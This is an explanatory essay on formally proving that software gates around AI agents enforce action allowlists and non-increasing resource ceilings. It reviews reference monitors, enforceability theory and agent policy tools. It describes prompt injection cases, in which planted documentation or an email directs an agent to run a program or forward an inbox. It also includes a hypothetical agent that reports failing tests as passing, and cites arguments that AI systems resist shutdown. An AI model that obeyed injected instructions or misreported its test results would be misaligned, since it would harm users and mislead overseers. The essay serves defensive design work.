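# Formally verified action allowlists and monotonic resource limits for AI systems

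## What an action allowlist, a resource ceiling and a proof about them are

An action allowlist specifies the only actions an AI system may take and the arguments permitted for each. Software around the system refuses everything else. A resource ceiling is the maximum total amount of a resource (money, running time, memory, or tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes) that the system may use. A ceiling is monotonic if it can change in only one direction, which here means that nothing within the system's reach can raise it. Both are constraints on ordinary software outside the AI model, and engineers can state them precisely enough to write a computer-checked proof that the software enforces them. Such a proof is attractive because it needs no assumptions about what the model is trying to do or how capable it is.

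### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal, by connecting its output to software that can carry out those actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes this exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, naming a tool and its arguments. The application runs its own code on those arguments, sends the result back, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. A schema fixes the form of each call, so a weather tool, for instance, takes a location and one of a short list of temperature units.

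A model can request an action, but *How tool use works*, from Anthropic, states that "The model never runs anything on its own". If the model proposes to erase a disk, it produces only structured text, and conventional code decides what happens next. *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, a course text from Aalto University, calls this point "the execution boundary". The gate belongs at this boundary and is the software that receives each proposed action and permits or refuses it.

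A scenario in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), shows why a gate is useful. A user asks a coding assistant with web access and a command shell to find a popular project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's documentation telling any AI that reads it to download and execute a certain program. The model treats the line as an instruction and calls the shell. Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validating its output before anything runs. A gate whose list contains no action for running downloaded programs would refuse that call, whether the model was malicious, deceived or confused.

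The gate has to check a call before it runs, however. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and those calls usually reach the developer's program only after they have finished. A gate inside that program usually can't block them, but the developer can still choose not to enable the tools.

### The two properties, and a running example

Write sₜ for the state at step t, which includes whatever the gate keeps track of, and P(s) for the set of actions permitted in state s. Let aₜ be the action that the software actually executes at step t. The allowlist property is

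aₜ ∈ P(sₜ) for every step t.

With Cₜ for the ceiling at step t, monotonicity is

Cₜ₊₁ ≤ Cₜ for every step t.

The allowlist formula applies only to executed actions, so the model can still propose anything. Because P depends on the state, the same upload can be allowed now and forbidden ten steps later.

The ceiling formula limits resource use only if the gate also refuses any action that would use more than the balance. The balance is Bₜ = Cₜ − Uₜ − Rₜ, where Cₜ is the ceiling, Uₜ is the amount used so far and Rₜ is the amount reserved for work in progress. Unlike the ceiling, the balance can rise, because reserved units may be returned unused.

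Take a coding agent with four actions and a ceiling of 100 units.

| Action | Arguments | The gate permits it when | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | a file path | the path lies inside the workspace (the project's own folder) | 1 |
| Run tests | the name of a test suite | the suite belongs to the project | 5 |
| Upload | a report and a host | the host is on a fixed list | 2 |
| Hand over | a task and a number of units, r | r is no more than the balance | r units, reserved |

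The first three also require a balance that covers the charge. Suppose the agent reads ten files, runs the tests four times and uploads one report. This uses 32 units and leaves a balance of 68. The agent then hands a task and 30 units to a sub-agent, a second AI process that works for it through the same gate, and the balance drops to 38. The sub-agent uses 12 units and finishes. The other 18 return to the agent, raising its balance to 56. The ceiling stays at 100 throughout.

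(Running tests is less innocent than it looks in the table. A test suite is a program, and a program can attempt whatever the machine allows.)

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved a policy of roughly this kind for PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework for building agents. The policy permits reads only within a configured workspace folder, calls only to tools on a list, and steps only up to a fixed limit.

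### What it means to prove them

Formal verification starts from a specification, a formal statement of what a program must guarantee. The two formulas above are the start of one. The engineer then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, and another program, the proof checker, checks each step. IEEE's *Formal verification* contrasts this with testing, which examines a finite set of executions, whereas a proof covers every behaviour the system can have within the assumptions of the mathematical model. Harrison's *Formal Verification* acknowledges that testing on chosen inputs catches bugs and raises confidence, but such testing is usually not exhaustive.

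A finite proof can cover every case, even though an agent can run indefinitely and propose anything at each step. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step.

A toy example is a counter n that starts at 0. Each request is to add some whole number k, zero or larger. The program has one rule: if n + k ≤ 100, replace n with n + k; otherwise, leave n alone. The claim is that n never exceeds 100.

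- At the start n is 0, and 0 ≤ 100.
- Suppose n ≤ 100 just before some request. If the comparison succeeds, the new value is n + k, which the program has that instant found to be at most 100. If it fails, n keeps its old value, which was at most 100 already.

By induction, the claim holds after any number of requests, of any size and in any order, which completes the proof. MIT OpenCourseWare material presents this form of reasoning as Floyd's Invariant Principle, and one of its first examples is a variable that never exceeds a certain value. The proof assumes nothing about who sends the requests or why. It treats the sender as a source of arbitrary numbers, so it applies unchanged when the sender is a language model.

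Suppose the programmer had written the comparison as n < 100. Tests that send only ones, only tens or only twenty-fives all pass, because the counter reaches exactly 100 and the program then refuses any further increase. The proof fails, however, because n ≤ 100 and n < 100 do not imply n + k ≤ 100. For example, if n = 99 and k = 50, the sum is 149.

A monotonic ceiling replaces the fixed 100 with a variable C, which starts at 100 and which an operator can lower but not raise. The program now compares n + k with C. The value of n still never exceeds 100, but the old invariant, n ≤ 100, is no longer enough to prove it. The invariant allows a state in which C is 500, where a request for 300 would go through. No real run reaches that state, but the inductive step has to cover it because the invariant is the step's only assumption.

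The remedy is to prove the stronger statement that n ≤ 100 *and* C ≤ 100. An accepted request changes n to n + k, and n + k ≤ C ≤ 100. Lowering the ceiling leaves n unchanged and keeps C below 100. Every step therefore preserves both parts, the second only because no operation raises C. Lecture notes from MIT define an invariant more loosely, as a predicate true in all reachable states. Much of the work in a real proof is turning a statement that is true in this looser sense into one that each step visibly preserves.

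The proof above holds only "within the assumptions of the model", and those assumptions also need checking. The proof used ordinary whole numbers, but computers store numbers in a fixed space. An eight-bit counter, for example, holds values up to 255 and then wraps round to zero. Suppose n = 100 and a request arrives for 200. The sum is 300, the machine stores it as 44, the comparison succeeds, and n becomes 44. The stored number has never exceeded 100, yet the system has used 300 units. Engineers who notice this gap can close it by proving that no overflow occurs, which Harrison mentions as worth establishing even without a full proof of correctness.

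### Where the idea came from

The idea of the gate dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted to share computers among people with different security clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what that would take. Earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel assumed that the malicious user was already a legitimate user who could write and run arbitrary programs on it.

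The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". The mechanism that implements the monitor has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof.
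- It must always be invoked. Later writers call this complete mediation; for an AI agent it is the condition that no effect on the outside world can occur without passing through the gate.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

Anderson used these requirements to fault GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, running on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was not always invoked, because the hardware suspended it whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, as it did for input and output. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

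The report also called for proof. The Air Force had been testing systems with "tiger teams", groups who tried to break into them. A successful break-in reveals a flaw, but Anderson pointed out that a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown, which is still true. No team known to the panel had failed. Certification should therefore rest on a proof that the model of the system is secure, followed by a formal demonstration at each stage of the design that the added detail stays faithful to the model.

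Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, applied the idea of provable limits to AI itself. He started from the view that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. For example, a robot that values winning at chess can play more chess with more computers, and cannot play when it is off. Omohundro (2008) expected external constraints on self-improvement to end in an arms race, but by 2011 he was proposing some. The slides for *Design principles for safe AGI* (Omohundro, 2011) list properties to prove about an early system. One is "Program will only use specified resources", which amounts to a resource ceiling. The others are that the system runs only on specified hardware, shuts down reliably in specified conditions, limits its self-improvement to specified types, and starts no computation that violates any of these properties.

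Omohundro's 2014 journal paper, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, describes such "provably safe but limited" systems as a first stage. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), he compared them to the wooden form that supports a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete. The limited systems would help design less limited successors and prove them safe. This plan is much more ambitious than a gate on a coding agent, and it depends on proofs about human values and governance that nobody knows how to write. The limits on the first stage do not depend on the rest of the plan and are useful without it.

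### Safe by construction and trained to be safe

A system is safe by construction against a particular failure if its design makes that failure impossible, and trained to be safe if training has made the failure unlikely.

SQL injection illustrates the difference. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the typed text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models offer no equivalent. Instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and training can only make the model less likely to confuse them. Prompt injection, the trick in the coding-assistant scenario, may therefore never have a complete fix. He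 recommends relying more on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

Moon and Varshney make the stronger claim that no method acting on the model can guarantee anything about every action it might emit, but that a verified layer around the model can. They compare the layer to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost. The claim seems right within its narrow terms. Their theorem assumes that every effect passes through the verified layer, and it covers only properties that can be expressed using actions, their arguments and the system's state. They leave truthfulness and manipulation to other methods.

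In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) does not want to rely on proof alone. "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on", he writes, and a system with a motive to break its constraints will look for places where the model is wrong. In his example, one virtual machine recovered a secret key from another, supposedly separate one by watching their shared instruction cache, a channel that a formal model of separate machines leaves out. He would therefore also choose the system's goals so that it "wants" to comply. He does not think this is enough by itself either, because the system's understanding of a constraint may differ from ours, and even a willing system may fail to find an action that satisfies it.

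The running example needs both for a more ordinary reason. Suppose the coding agent runs the tests, sees three fail, writes a report saying that all passed, and uploads it to a listed host. Even a perfectly verified gate lets the report through, because each action was on the list and the balance covered each charge.

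## Deciding which failures a gate and a ceiling can rule out

The false test report passed the gate because the policy had no rule about whether reports are true. An engineer can fix some omissions by adding a rule, but some requirements can't be enforced by any gate. It is better to identify those before starting a proof.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps one at a time and stop the program when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls, Anderson-style reference monitors and gates all belong to this class. Such a monitor has information only about the run so far, not about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different input.

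From these restrictions Schneider derived three conditions on any policy that a monitor can enforce:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no continuation can mend it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that a later step will put it right.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

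A policy that meets all three is a safety property. The word is technical here: something bad never happens, and if it does happen, one can point to the step. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give a formal definition, which in words is:

Φ is a safety property if every run that violates Φ has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates Φ.

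Both formulas for the coding agent fit this definition. If the agent deletes a file at step 12 and deletion is not in P(s₁₂), the first twelve steps already violate a formula, and no later step can undo the violation. The same is true if the ceiling rises at step 12.

The theorem shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that isn't a safety property, but it doesn't show that monitors can enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a guarantee that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. A violation can be detected after a finite time, but a monitor can't prevent it, because time keeps passing after the program is stopped. If the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the count runs out, although whoever is waiting may then never get the resource. *Computability Classes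 for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) adds a condition that Schneider had left implicit, that the monitor must be able to compute whether a finite run breaks the policy. The paper shows that even with this condition, the class still contains policies that no real monitor can enforce.

Schneider writes enforceable policies as security automata, which define a set of states and the steps permitted in each. One of his examples forbids sending any message after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits everything. The first read moves it to a state with no transition for a send, so the monitor stops any program that attempts one. Two monitors running side by side enforce both of their policies, so an engineer can treat the allowlist and the ceiling separately.

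### Liveness and non-interference

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. "The agent eventually finishes the task" is an example. After a million steps without finishing, the agent could still finish at the next one, so a monitor can never declare a violation. In Schneider's example of a shop, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop.

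Many real requirements, such as "answer every customer and never disclose another customer's data", mix safety and liveness. Ligatti and colleagues cite a result that any such property combines one safety property and one liveness property. The gate can enforce the safety part.

A gate can't enforce non-interference, the requirement that a secret have no influence on what an outsider can observe, for a different reason. Suppose two agents each read a file that holds either 0 or 1, then upload one word to a listed host. Agent A always uploads "green". Agent B uploads "green" if the file holds 0 and "red" if it holds 1. When the file holds 0, the gate sees the same run from both agents: a read, then an upload of "green". B leaks the file's contents and A doesn't, but their actions would have differed only if the file had held 1. The gate has to treat identical runs identically, so it can't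 stop B without also stopping A. Non-interference is a hyperproperty, which is a requirement on a whole set of runs rather than on each run separately.

Refusing more actions can even create a leak. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between outputting "red" and "green", so its choice reveals nothing about a file that holds 0 or 1. If a rule then refuses "red" when the file holds 0 and "green" when it holds 1, any word that gets out reveals what the file holds, even though the rule only removes possible runs. Safety properties don't have this problem because, as Schneider points out, removing runs never violates them.

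An engineer can instead enforce a stricter rule, "no upload after reading the file", which stops both A and B and keeps the file's contents from leaving in an upload. Schneider observes that all monitors said to prevent information flow rely on a stricter rule of this kind, which may also block harmless runs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict rule for coding agents. Its monitor labels files as public or sensitive. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the monitor treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the script copied nothing. The monitor therefore permits the agent to upload a status report, but refuses the same command once the agent has copied a secret inventory into that report.

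An engineer can also change what the program receives. Hamlen and colleagues consider a policy under which a program must behave as though a certain secret file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this, since it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. But an engineer can rewrite the program to omit the file from every directory listing, so nobody has to work out whether the program would have reacted to it. Similarly, an engineer can filter the results of an agent's permitted reads.

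### Holding actions back

A gate doesn't have to shut the agent down at the first bad proposal. Schneider considered notifying the program so that it could choose another step, and found that this doesn't increase the set of policies a gate can enforce. A gate that can hold actions back can enforce more policies.

Ligatti and colleagues model this with an edit automaton, a monitor that can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. The monitor queues the program's actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect. Once the queued sequence satisfies the policy, the monitor carries it out. They proved that such a monitor can enforce every renewal property, provided that doing nothing satisfies the policy and that the monitor can decide whether any given finite run satisfies it. A property is a renewal property when an endless run is valid exactly when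 infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid.

For a coding agent, such a policy might require every batch of edits to end with a passing test run. A half-finished batch violates the policy, but a later passing test run can fix the violation, so this is not a safety property. The monitor can still enforce the policy by keeping the edits in a scratch copy and applying them to the real project only after the tests pass.

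The method works only for actions that the monitor can postpone. It can't postpone an email or a payment if the agent's next step depends on the recipient's response, because the monitor would have to let the action through to get that response and couldn't then undo it. The method also can't guarantee that a run terminates, because every finite beginning of an endless run would have been acceptable had the run stopped there.

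### From "eventually stops" to "stops within n steps"

A resource ceiling deals with termination by replacing the liveness property "the agent eventually stops" with the requirement "the agent takes at most n actions". This requirement is a safety property because a violation would show at action n + 1, which the gate can refuse.

The argument is short. Suppose every action uses at least one unit that never comes back, so that after t actions Uₜ ≥ t. The gate keeps Uₜ ≤ Cₜ, and monotonicity gives Cₜ ≤ C₀, where C₀ is the ceiling at the start. Then

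t ≤ Uₜ ≤ Cₜ ≤ C₀,

and an agent that starts with 100 units takes at most 100 actions. If the agent could raise its own ceiling, the last inequality would fail and the chain would put no limit on t.

The coding agent's rules for deducting units do not quite meet the assumption, because handing over a task only reserves units. The agent can hand a sub-agent a task with one unit, and the sub-agent can finish at once and return the unit unused. They can repeat this forever without using any of the 100 units. Permanently deducting one unit for each hand-over prevents this. Refused proposals raise the same problem, because a model that keeps proposing forbidden actions takes no action and uses no units. To ensure that the whole system stops, the engineer has to deduct units for proposals as well or set a separate ceiling on tokens.

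The ceiling also stops an agent that would have finished at action 101. Hamlen and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for programs. No checker can decide for every program whether it eventually terminates, but a checker can decide whether a program terminates within 100 steps, because the program can read at most 100 symbols in that time and the checker can try every combination. A checker that accepts only programs that pass this test therefore rejects some that would have terminated later.

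Stopping an agent at its ceiling must also be harmless. If an agent takes money out of one account and reaches its ceiling before paying it into another, the money is in neither account, even though the ceiling was enforced correctly. Designers can prevent this by making the transfer a single action, or by reserving enough of the agent's remaining allowance for both steps before the first begins.

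### The objection from the halting problem

Some writers argue that containment is impossible in principle because nobody can decide what an arbitrary program will do. They start from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, reduce the question of harm to this one. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could decide, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. Now take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions:

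1. Run T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. Call HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people.

HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore show whether T halts on I, which no procedure can do for every T and I, so Harm does not exist. The paper calls a machine "containable" if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Since such a strategy would require Harm, the paper concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

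The reduction is correct, but the definition requires the controller to predict harm before the program runs and to permit everything harmless. A gate has a much easier task because it doesn't have to do either. If HaltHarm runs behind a gate whose list does not include HarmHumans(), the program runs T for as long as its ceiling allows. If T halts in that time, the program requests HarmHumans() and the gate refuses. Otherwise, the program never makes the request. No one has to know in advance whether T will halt. Hamlen and colleagues make the general point that deciding in advance that a program will never perform a prohibited action is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can still enforce the prohibition by intervening when the action is about to occur.

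Alfonseca and colleagues show how hard prediction is in practice with busy beavers, very small programs that run for a very long time before halting. One with only five states runs for 47,176,870 steps. Forecasting such behaviour from the program's text is difficult, but a ceiling of 1,000 steps stops this program at step 1,000, as it would any other program still running. More recently, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* adds Gödel's incompleteness theorems to the argument and concludes that sufficiently powerful models will behave unpredictably. That may be right, but the proof about the gate already allows for any proposal at any step.

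The objection still has some force because real harm, unlike HarmHumans(), is not a single, labelled operation. It can come from a series of permitted actions, and "harms humans" is not a statement about actions, arguments and the state of a gate. Alfonseca and colleagues also reject restricting the programs themselves. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and that formal verification can't handle these. A gate leaves the AI's own program unrestricted, so this argument doesn't affect the proof, but it does limit the proof's usefulness in such work, where an action's effect on people depends on facts about the world that an allowlist doesn't contain.

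### Permissions that can grow

Undecidability is a more practical problem when the allowlist itself can change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), studied systems in which programs can alter the table of users, files and rights while they run. Langweg, in *HRU Harrison Ruzzo Ullman Model*, lists the basic operations as entering or deleting a right, creating or deleting a subject (a user or program), and creating or deleting an object such as a file. Harrison and colleagues asked whether a given subject can ever acquire a given right to a given object. This literature calls that the "safety" question, but it is unrelated to Schneider's safety properties. They found an algorithm for restricted cases and proved, "under surprisingly weak assumptions", that none exists in general. Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, outlines the proof,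 which makes the table of rights imitate a general-purpose computer, so that deciding whether a right can be acquired would require deciding whether that computer halts.

Some agent frameworks may let agents create other agents and grant them permissions under flexible rules. The gate can still check each request against the current permission table, but there may be no way to compute in advance whether the rules will ever give an upload permission to an agent that should not have it.

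Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that the question is undecidable even for monotonic systems, but "monotonic" there describes the opposite direction from a monotonic ceiling. A monotonic protection system never deletes rights, so permissions can only accumulate, whereas a monotonic ceiling never rises. Specialists have also made mistakes about monotonicity. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* traces an error in the 1976 paper to the assumption that systems whose commands each perform a single basic operation are monotonic for this analysis.

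If an agent's permissions can only shrink, the question is trivial, because the agent can hold a right later only if it holds it now. If agents can delegate, each must also be limited to passing on rights it has. The group can then never gain a right that none of them held at the start. Restricting a protection system's rules to get an answer is an old approach. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter from O'Reilly, reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also in 1976, presented a specific system whose security can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

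### Building only from a provable class

Undecidability results concern arbitrary programs, but an engineer can choose which program to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They begin with Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result by showing that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what a program computes. They then take a finite set of models and operations, with proofs that the models have some property and that the operations preserve it. Every finite combination therefore has the property, which yields an infinite family of systems with a proof for each. This is the same induction as in the example of the counter, applied to how a system is put together instead of how it runs.

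Their most practical construction is a filter. A judge function J(i, o) returns true or false for an output o given an input i. If J returns false, the system replaces the output with a fallback that J approves, so it can never emit an output that J rejects. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- J is computable. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already expressed human values and preferences as such a function, and they acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty.
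- Every input has at least one approved output, which the system can supply.
- The model halts, since J can't examine an output that never arrives. One pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, but an agent runs its model in a loop that may not. They propose a global step counter that forces the loop to end.

An allowlist gate is a filter of this kind in which the judge J only checks whether the action is on the list, and the fallback is a refusal. The model doesn't need to halt, because a model that never answers takes no action. The proof is easy because J isn't designed to capture human values.

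Guaranteeing that a system halts does not always make its other properties, including alignment, decidable, although Melo and colleagues also claim that it does. For any program T, we can write a new program that accepts a number k, runs T for k steps, and outputs "bad" if T has halted by then. The new program halts on every input, but deciding whether it can ever output "bad" means deciding whether T halts, which is undecidable in general. The claim does hold when one fixed limit covers all inputs, because a checker can then try everything the program has time to read. In their own worked case, inputs have a fixed length of L bits, so there are 2^L inputs to check, which they describe as decidable but intractable. A ceiling set in advance is therefore more useful to a verifier than a guarantee that the system eventually halts.

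They also suggest giving the AI a utility function with a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward. This stops only a system that maximises the function, whereas an external counter works on any system, as long as every step passes through it.

### Sorting failures by the harm

An engineer can use these results to sort failures before designing anything. Suppose the coding agent can also create new source files but not overwrite old ones, and its tests run in a sandbox where they can't delete project files or reach the network. Each cell of the table gives the constraint that rules out the harm in that row when it arises from the cause in that column.

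| Harm | Misaligned goals | Injected instructions | Bug in the agent | Operator's mistaken request | Runaway loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, where the job needs none | Allowlist | Allowlist | Allowlist | Allowlist | Allowlist |
| Mass deletion, where the job needs some | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Data leak to an unlisted host | Allowlist | Allowlist | Allowlist | Allowlist | Allowlist |
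| Data leak inside a permitted report | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Overspending | Ceiling | Ceiling | Ceiling | Ceiling | Ceiling |
| Deceptive text | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Malicious code in a permitted file | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The values within each row are the same because the proof, like the one for the counter, does not include the cause as a variable. The serious failures Moon and Varshney have in mind include theft of model weights, irreversible payments, changes to databases and tampering with monitoring. Each of these requires an action that crosses the boundary.

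If a job requires deleting files, the agent needs a delete action. The allowlist can restrict that action to a temporary folder, for example, and a ceiling can limit how many files the agent deletes.

The entry for a leak inside a permitted report depends on how strict the allowlist is. Under the current rules, the agent can read a secret in the workspace and put it in a report for a listed host. Each upload uses two units, so the ceiling of 100 allows at most 50 such reports, which limits the size of the leak but doesn't prevent it. A rule that forbids uploads after a sensitive read would change the entry to "allowlist", but it would also block some harmless uploads.

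No comparable rule is available for deceptive text or malicious code. A sabotaged source file, like the false test report, can arrive by the same route as a sound one. The damage comes later, when somebody believes the report or runs the code outside the gate. According to Sistla and colleagues, no formal guardrail can stop purely semantic attacks of this kind and still leave the agent useful.

The columns for bugs and operator error cover only mistakes on the agent's side of the gate. An operator who types 1,000 for the ceiling instead of 100, or adds the wrong host to the list, has changed the policy, and a verified gate will enforce the mistaken policy.

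## Drawing up the list of permitted actions

Much of a verified gate's value depends on how people draw up its list. The first choice is how general to make the actions.

### Narrow actions and general ones

Suppose the operator of the coding agent adds a fifth action, "run any command", because the agent sometimes needs to rename a file or count its lines. The gate still confines Read to the workspace, but the agent can now use a command to print any file on the machine. Another command can send that file to any host, so the list of upload hosts no longer restricts anything. The ceiling also weakens, because if the gate deducts 5 units per command, it deducts only 5 for a command that starts a script making a thousand uploads.

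The allowlist property still holds, because every command is on the list. But the agent can do anything that any single entry allows, and the new entry allows everything the operator wrote the other four to exclude. Two entries that look harmless can together have the same effect. Without the sandbox around the tests, an agent allowed to create source files and run tests could run any program as a test.

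The operator can restore the guarantee by replacing "run any command" with the uses that prompted it:

- Rename takes an existing file and an unused name, both inside the workspace.
- Count lines takes a file inside the workspace.

The code behind each action receives its arguments as separate values and never pastes them into a command line. If a file name contains a second command, that command is treated as part of the name and doesn't run, much as a parameterised query treats user input as data. The drawback is that the agent is limited to uses the operator foresaw. It can't chain commands or write a short script to convert some files until somebody writes and reviews another action. *CapSeal* (2026) applies the same idea to passwords and keys. A broker holds them, and the agent can use them only through typed operations for web requests and remote logins.

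The alternative is to keep the general action and inspect each program before it runs. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) did this for an agent that acts by running Python, using rules that look for signs of danger in the source code. One rule pauses a program for a person to inspect if it both contacts a website outside a whitelist and writes out what it receives. To detect deletion, they suggest searching the code for the shell's delete command. But Python has its own functions for deleting files, and a program can assemble a command's name while it runs, so such a rule catches only the forms of deletion its writer anticipated.

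One test of the rules used RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper's claimed rate of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. For side channels, which leak information through clues such as timing, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. Human reviewers released 58 of the 333 flagged programs as harmless.

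### Arguments, and the answer to everything else

In July 2024, the agent security company Invariant Labs proposed an early rule-based check for agents. Its analyser reads the trace (user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool outputs) and determines before each tool call whether the operator's rules permit it. Invariant Labs called an agent "provably secure" if it satisfied those rules, so the guarantee depends entirely on the rules. According to Snyk Labs, the company's later tools include runtime guardrails and a scanner that manages whitelists of approved entities.

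Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define rules over tool names and arguments. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions, which can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. A rule for the coding agent might read:

allow Upload when host is in {reports.example.org}

The gate permits a call exactly when at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. It therefore refuses any call that no rule mentions. In the paper's main example, an agent is asked to post a summary of recent emails to the Slack account "alice". One email contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The policy allows Slack messages to alice but has no rule for sending email, so the gate blocks the forwarding. A list like this can't catch permitted actions that are harmful only in sequence, because the gate checks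 each call separately, a limit that *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) stresses.

Unlike Progent, AgentSpec allows any action that no rule matches. Each of its rules has a trigger, some conditions and a response. If the writer forgets a rule, AgentSpec may let a harmful action through, whereas Progent may stop the agent from completing a task. An engineer could make AgentSpec work as an allowlist by writing one rule that stops every action not on a given list.

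Conditions on arguments are worth the extra work. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removes unneeded tools before the run but ignores arguments. That defence completed fewer tasks than Progent and let more attacks succeed, because it could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

A condition also has to test what a name refers to, not just how it is written. The path "workspace/../keys" begins with the workspace's name but leads outside it, so the gate has to resolve a path before checking whether it is inside the workspace.

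### One list, or one for each task

The same action can be safe in one job and dangerous in another. An agent needs to send email if the user asks it to email Alice an update, but not if the user asks for a summary of unread messages, any of which might contain injected instructions. A single fixed list has to cover every job the agent might get, so it's broader than any one job requires, but people need to review it only once. Shi and colleagues think existing policy languages, such as Cedar for cloud services, don't suit agents because an agent's needs change during a task.

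Progent therefore uses a language model to write a policy for each task. The model writes the first version from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. It then proposes updates as tool results arrive. In the Slack example, the agent learns from the first email that it needs to post a message, and later learns which account to use.

A separate check limits these updates. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P permits. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

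A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and otherwise an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical constraints can all hold at once, searches each tool for arguments that P′ permits and P refuses. If a rule changes from "any Slack account" to "alice", no such arguments exist, and the update takes effect automatically. If the rule changes from "alice" to "bob", the solver finds one. The update then needs approval, even though the list is no longer than before. Between approvals, the permitted sets can only shrink:

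A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this "monotonic confinement". It limits what an injected instruction can gain when a careful human approves expansions, but it guarantees nothing if software approves every expansion.

Operators can also add a fixed policy that takes priority over the task policy. The paper claims that the two together never permit more than the fixed policy alone, but this doesn't follow from its algorithm. When the fixed policy has no rule for a call, the task policy decides and may permit a call that the fixed policy alone would refuse by default. The task policy can't override an explicit prohibition, so an operator who wants a permanent ban has to write it as a "forbid" rule in the fixed policy.

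### Who writes the rules

Models can write rules quickly, but the rules are often too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 examples from a tenth of the RedCode-Exec cases, and its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the rest. Some misses came from rules that protected only the configuration files named in the examples. For a household robot that had to avoid unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering plants.

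People who write policies by hand can use knowledge that a model lacks. On ASB (Agent Security Bench), most of the attacks that got past Progent's model-written policies used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate to 0%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) counters that writing policies by hand is error-prone and that Progent's guarantee holds only if the policies are correct and complete. It also warns that injected text in a tool result could lead the update mechanism to loosen a policy. The solver check detects when a policy has been loosened, but someone still has to reject the change.

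A list that a model writes for itself gives no independent protection if the model has bad goals, because it could grant itself the permissions it needs to pursue them. In Progent's main experiments, gpt-4o both acts as the agent and writes the policy. This is reasonable under the paper's assumptions that the user is benign and the attacker controls only outside data, because gpt-4o writes the first policy before it reads anything from the attacker.

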